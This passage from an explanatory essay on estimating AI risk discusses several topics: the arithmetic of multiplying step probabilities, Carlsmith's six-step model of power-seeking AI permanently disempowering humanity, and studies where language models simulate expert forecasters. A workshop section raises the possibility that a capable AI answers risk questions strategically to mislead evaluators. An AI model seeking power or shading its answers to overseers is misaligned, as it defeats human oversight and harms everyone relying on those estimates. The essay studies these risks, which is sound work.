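Multiplying can also understate the risk when the steps have a common cause. Suppose AI systems are equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and each step has a 90% chance of happening if they are hard to control and a 50% chance if they are easy. Each step then has a 70% chance on average, but the chance of all five is (0.9⁵ + 0.5⁵)/2, or 31%. The correct probabilities for the five steps, each given that the earlier ones happened, are 70%, 76%, 81%, 84% and 87%, because each step that happens makes it more likely that the systems are hard to control. An assistant that considers each step on its own would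 answer 70% five times and arrive at 17%.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts and note that most current risk models assume independence. Modelling the connections is laborious because five quantities have ten pairs that might be related, and ten quantities have 45. Other routes to the same harm also raise the total probability. For example, adding an independent route with a 10% chance raises it from 17% to 25%.

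Asking for the overall risk in one question avoids multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, but a detailed story may seem more likely than it is, and noise distorts small probabilities. In Costello and Watts's model of human judgement, a 5% rate of misreading cases raises the average estimate of a 1% risk to 5.9%. The same noise lowers the average estimate for a step with a 90% probability to 86%. Multiplying five such estimates gives 47%, compared with a true product of 59%. Noise can therefore lead people to overestimate a small risk when asked about it in one question, and to underestimate a large risk when it is split into steps.

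### Carlsmith's six steps

The best-known estimate of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), where the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. The table compares his figures with those in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, by the forecaster Eli Lifland. Each step in the table assumes the ones above it.

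| Step | Carlsmith | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| People can build and afford highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand power | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that would not seek power against people's wishes are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% |
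| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 80% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 95% |
| All six | 5% | 30% |

The totals differ by a factor of nearly six. On a logarithmic scale, which turns multiplication into addition, three-quarters of that difference comes from the two steps that Carlsmith put at 40%. Those two steps are therefore the first ones to examine when judging which total is closer to the truth.

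Lifland argued that breaking the risk into steps biases people towards low answers. It encourages readers to ask whether a particular system will do harm, when safety requires every developer to avoid deploying a harmful one. If 20 developers each had an independent 5% chance of deploying such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. He added that people hesitate to give very high probabilities even when they are warranted. Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, also called Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. According to Lifland, Soares would have preferred to divide the risk into alternative routes rather than steps that must all occur.

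Carlsmith had anticipated much of this, warning that people may not fully imagine the earlier steps having happened, that adding steps tends to lower the total, and that catastrophe could come without all six steps happening. But he pointed out that using fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. His total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he tried low and high figures for the steps, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised that estimate to more than 10%.

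Superforecasters who worked through the same argument gave typical answers of 25%, 5% and 40% for its last three steps. These multiply to 0.5%, so the probability of all six steps can't be higher than that, but the group's estimate was 1%. Each forecaster may still have been consistent, because the typical answers may come from different people.

### Language models in the role of experts

Risk models with dozens of quantities need far more estimates than experts have time to give, so researchers have tried using language models. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, calculated the yearly damage from a type of cyberattack as

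number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

The probability of success is itself a product of several steps. The researchers first estimated each quantity assuming attackers get no real help from AI. They then chose test tasks of increasing difficulty and asked how each quantity would change if attackers had an AI that could solve every task up to a given difficulty.

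Nine human cybersecurity experts gave estimates and ranges for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, then discussed them in a workshop and revised them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered in the roles of five invented experts. It did only one round because a second had made little difference in trials. A simulation then drew random values from the ranges and combined them into a total.

The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of the other quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The five simulated experts also differed less from one another than the human experts did. When the researchers combined these estimates, the human experts' forecast rise in total risk was much larger than the model's, in places more than ten times as large.

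Fairly close answers can produce such different totals because they are multiplied together. Suppose a model's probabilities are 6% lower than people's at each of six steps, and its figures for attackers, attempts and damage are half of theirs. The lower probabilities reduce the total to 69% of the human figure, and the three halved figures reduce it to an eighth of that. The human total is then nearly 12 times the model's, although no single answer differs by more than a factor of two.

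The ranges matter as well as the best guesses. Murray and colleagues calculated the average of an uncertain quantity roughly as

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6.

In the other eight scenarios, only the simulated experts estimated AI's effect. They often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the ones they had been shown, which can lower the average even when the best guess rises. Suppose the best guess without AI is 10 attackers, with a range from 5 to 60 and an average of 17.5. If a simulated expert says that AI raises the best guess to 11, with a range from 8 to 14, the average falls to 11. Something like this contributed to a strange result in two scenarios, where the AI of the time appeared to reduce the risk.

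### Risk that falls as AI improves

The simulated experts sometimes estimated a lower risk for a more capable AI. This breaks a rule much like the conjunction rule. An AI that can solve every task up to the hardest can do everything a weaker one can, so it should help attackers at least as much.

Murray and colleagues suggest that the model may have judged how relevant each task was to the attack rather than how capable an AI must be to solve it. They also note that the human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to make their estimates rise steadily. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) supports the second explanation. In that study, simulated experts kept a record of their earlier answers, and in a related task their estimates rose with difficulty, as people's did. The study used different models, so the record may not be the only cause, but models in other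 studies have also contradicted themselves less when they could see related questions together.

### Too cautious, or swayed by what people can picture

Murray and colleagues think their simulated experts may systematically underestimate the total risk, but the simulated experts could also overestimate it. People tend to overestimate the probability of events they can easily picture, as the forecasters in Istanbul did, and a wave of attacks is easy to picture when an AI can solve very hard security problems.

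Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that caution is not a general trait of models. They gave the same ransomware questions to GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and compared the answers with those of the same nine human experts. The table shows the median estimates for the most capable AI in the study. The last row is the product of the two above it.

| Quantity | Without AI | People | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
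|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |
| Total attempts | 2,000 | 12,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 |

GPT-5.1's estimates implied somewhat fewer attempts than the people's did, while Opus 4.1's implied 13 times as many as the people's. Both models mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement. GPT-5.1 treated an AI that solves the hardest task as a capable assistant to existing attackers, while Opus 4.1 predicted that it would enable many new ones. The choice of model therefore affected the estimates far more than any tendency the two models shared.

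The human answers are not a reliable standard either. One of the nine experts gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, and another gave the same answer for every level of capability. Lorenz and Fritz also repeated an earlier study of a similar question, in which two panels of human experts had differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was within 5 points of one panel.

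Both models gave lower estimates than human experts on one subject unrelated to AI. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known survey about melting ice sheets, the models' median for the rise in sea level by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 millimetres, while the experts' was 120. Low estimates of AI risk may therefore reflect how these models estimate uncertain quantities in general, and are not by themselves evidence of a tendency to understate the dangers of AI in particular.

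Actual losses could eventually show which reading is right. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, researchers can find the mistake. But victims often conceal attacks, and as attackers adopt AI, it becomes harder to know how much damage they would have done without it.

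### Missing base rates and published figures

Only some AI risks are hard to estimate for lack of past cases. Ransomware attacks are common, so a model can start from their frequency. Even a record without any cases is informative. If a certain kind of attack has not happened in 50 years, an annual chance above about 6% is hard to believe, because at 6% a gap that long would occur less than 5% of the time. However, a new technology can make the old rate obsolete. Loss of human control over AI has no past cases, so forecasters have no base rate to neglect, and base-rate neglect is a poor description of their errors. They have to choose a comparison, such as earlier technologies or earlier predictions of disaster, and each leads to a different estimate.

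Published estimates of AI risk are easy to find and vary widely. Carlsmith's report alone contains 5% and "more than 10%". MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. An assistant that finds one of these figures may shift its own estimate towards it, which is not always an error. No published experiment seems to have varied the figure in the prompt and measured how much a model's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe changes.

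One case in Lorenz and Fritz's study shows how a group's answers can mislead a model. The briefing material stated that 30% of victims pay a ransom and that those who pay give $550,000 on average. The experts had to estimate the average ransom once attackers had AI. It was unclear whether to include victims who pay nothing, which would make the starting figure 30% of $550,000, or $165,000. Four of the five simulated experts in each model's panel started from $165,000, while the human experts started from $550,000. One Opus 4.1 expert also started from $550,000 and answered $575,000. After seeing a summary of the panel's lower answers, it called itself an outlier and cut its estimate to $275,000. The GPT-5.1 expert in the same position kept its answer, saying that the others were probably answering a different question.

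### Changing the words

The ransom question also comes closest to testing the effect of wording. When Lorenz and Fritz stated explicitly that they meant victims who pay, every simulated expert's first answer for the weakest AI came within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median rose from $180,000 to $575,000, so one unclear phrase had changed its estimate by a factor of about three. This was due to ambiguity rather than bias, since both readings were reasonable. The $165,000 did not appear in Opus 4.1's written explanations, and the researchers found it only by reading the model's reasoning.

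There seems to be no published test of whether a model's stated chance of AI catastrophe changes with the wording. Framing clearly affects how people react to a number. One comment on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk implies 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, which seemed far too confident, even though the two statements are equivalent.

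Carlsmith himself reworded the argument, writing a version with three steps (65% × 35% × 20%) and versions about avoiding catastrophe, and all of them implied a risk of about 5%. The three-step version covers every scenario in the longer one, so its total should be at least as high, but it is 4.6% rather than 5.1%, a gap small enough to be rounding. The agreement is weak evidence, because Carlsmith knew his earlier answers and had tried to make the figures consistent. A language model can do this test better than a person, since a new conversation contains no trace of the previous answer.

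### What the workshop recommends

The experts at the workshop did not settle whether simulated experts are good enough. Some objected that nobody has shown the simulated experts' answers to be accurate, while others stressed that few people understand both AI and the relevant dangers. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the systems giving the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. A more capable system might also recognise that it is being asked for a risk estimate and answer strategically. Jackson and colleagues recommend combining simulated experts with human oversight, and they consider comparing different models a higher research priority than comparing different prompts. Lorenz and Fritz's data support that ranking. In the first round, experts simulated by the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while the same simulated expert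 run on different models differed by 4.8. After the simulated experts saw a summary of the panel's views, these differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points.

The report also favours using several risk models with different assumptions. If the models give different estimates of the total damage but all give the same ranking of two safety measures, the ranking may still be useful. A model that covers only a few scenarios gives a lower bound on the total risk, which can help in comparing safety measures but is not enough to declare a system safe.

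Jackson and colleagues call for independent evaluators, shared records of incidents, and legal protection for companies that report dangers in good faith. They want developers to disclose the assumptions behind their estimates, but to share the most sensitive details only with trusted bodies. The workshop's participants broadly agreed that a major new AI system or a failed assumption should prompt an update, even if none is scheduled.

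### Checks that do not need the outcome

A user can start by asking for the overall risk in one conversation and for each step in others. If the direct answer is 20% and the steps multiply to 3%, at least one of the two estimates is wrong. In a discussion of *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a post about the SaferAI method that Murray and colleagues used, one commenter guessed that asking experts directly about the outcome would work better than calculating it from steps. A user who asks both ways doesn't have to choose between the methods in advance. If the steps share a cause, as they do in the example of systems that are hard to control, the answers for later steps should also rise.

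Consistency checks can also expose vagueness in a set of published figures. If 18 kinds of catastrophe each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one is 85% if they are independent, but only 10% if they would all happen together or not at all. A model that accepts the 18 figures should be able to estimate where the overall chance lies in that range and explain why.

Answers about small risks are better compared as ratios, because a gap of a few percentage points can be larger than the risk itself. On Yuan's pairs of opposite questions, GPT-5.1's two answers typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%, and even a quarter of that error would be larger than a 5% risk. Users could ask for the chance of catastrophe and the chance of avoiding it, several times each and in separate conversations, to see whether a stated 5% means anything more precise than "unlikely".

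Sensitivity analysis, which means changing one input at a time to see how much the total changes, shows which answers need the most work. Raising a 40% step to 80% doubles the total, but raising a 95% step to 100% adds only about a twentieth.

Coherent answers can still all be wrong. Forecasters need outcomes to check them, and the most important outcomes may take too long to arrive. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts gave a median annual chance of 0.3% for a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several abilities. The chance of a century without such an epidemic would be 74% at the lower rate and 22% at the higher one, so even a hundred years without one would favour the lower estimate by only 3.4 to 1.

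The abilities are much easier to check. One of them was matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If the annual risk is 0.3% without the abilities and five times that with them, a forecaster who gives them a 20% chance should estimate the risk at 0.54%, and one who gives them an 80% chance should estimate it at 1.26%. Events can soon show which forecaster was right about the abilities, but not whether the abilities multiply the risk by five. Experiments can test parts of that link by measuring how much better novices do at a task with help from an AI.

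Lorenz and Fritz had models simulate experts on a related question with known answers: how often AI agents succeed on cybersecurity tests. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1 were off by about 4.5 to 6 points on average. That is a good result, but the models saw how other agents had scored on the same test. On one of the three tests, the largest errors came when the agent being predicted had outperformed every agent the model was shown. Estimates of future AI risk nearly always concern systems that outperform earlier ones, so accuracy on agents similar to the examples is only modest evidence that a model's risk estimates are right.
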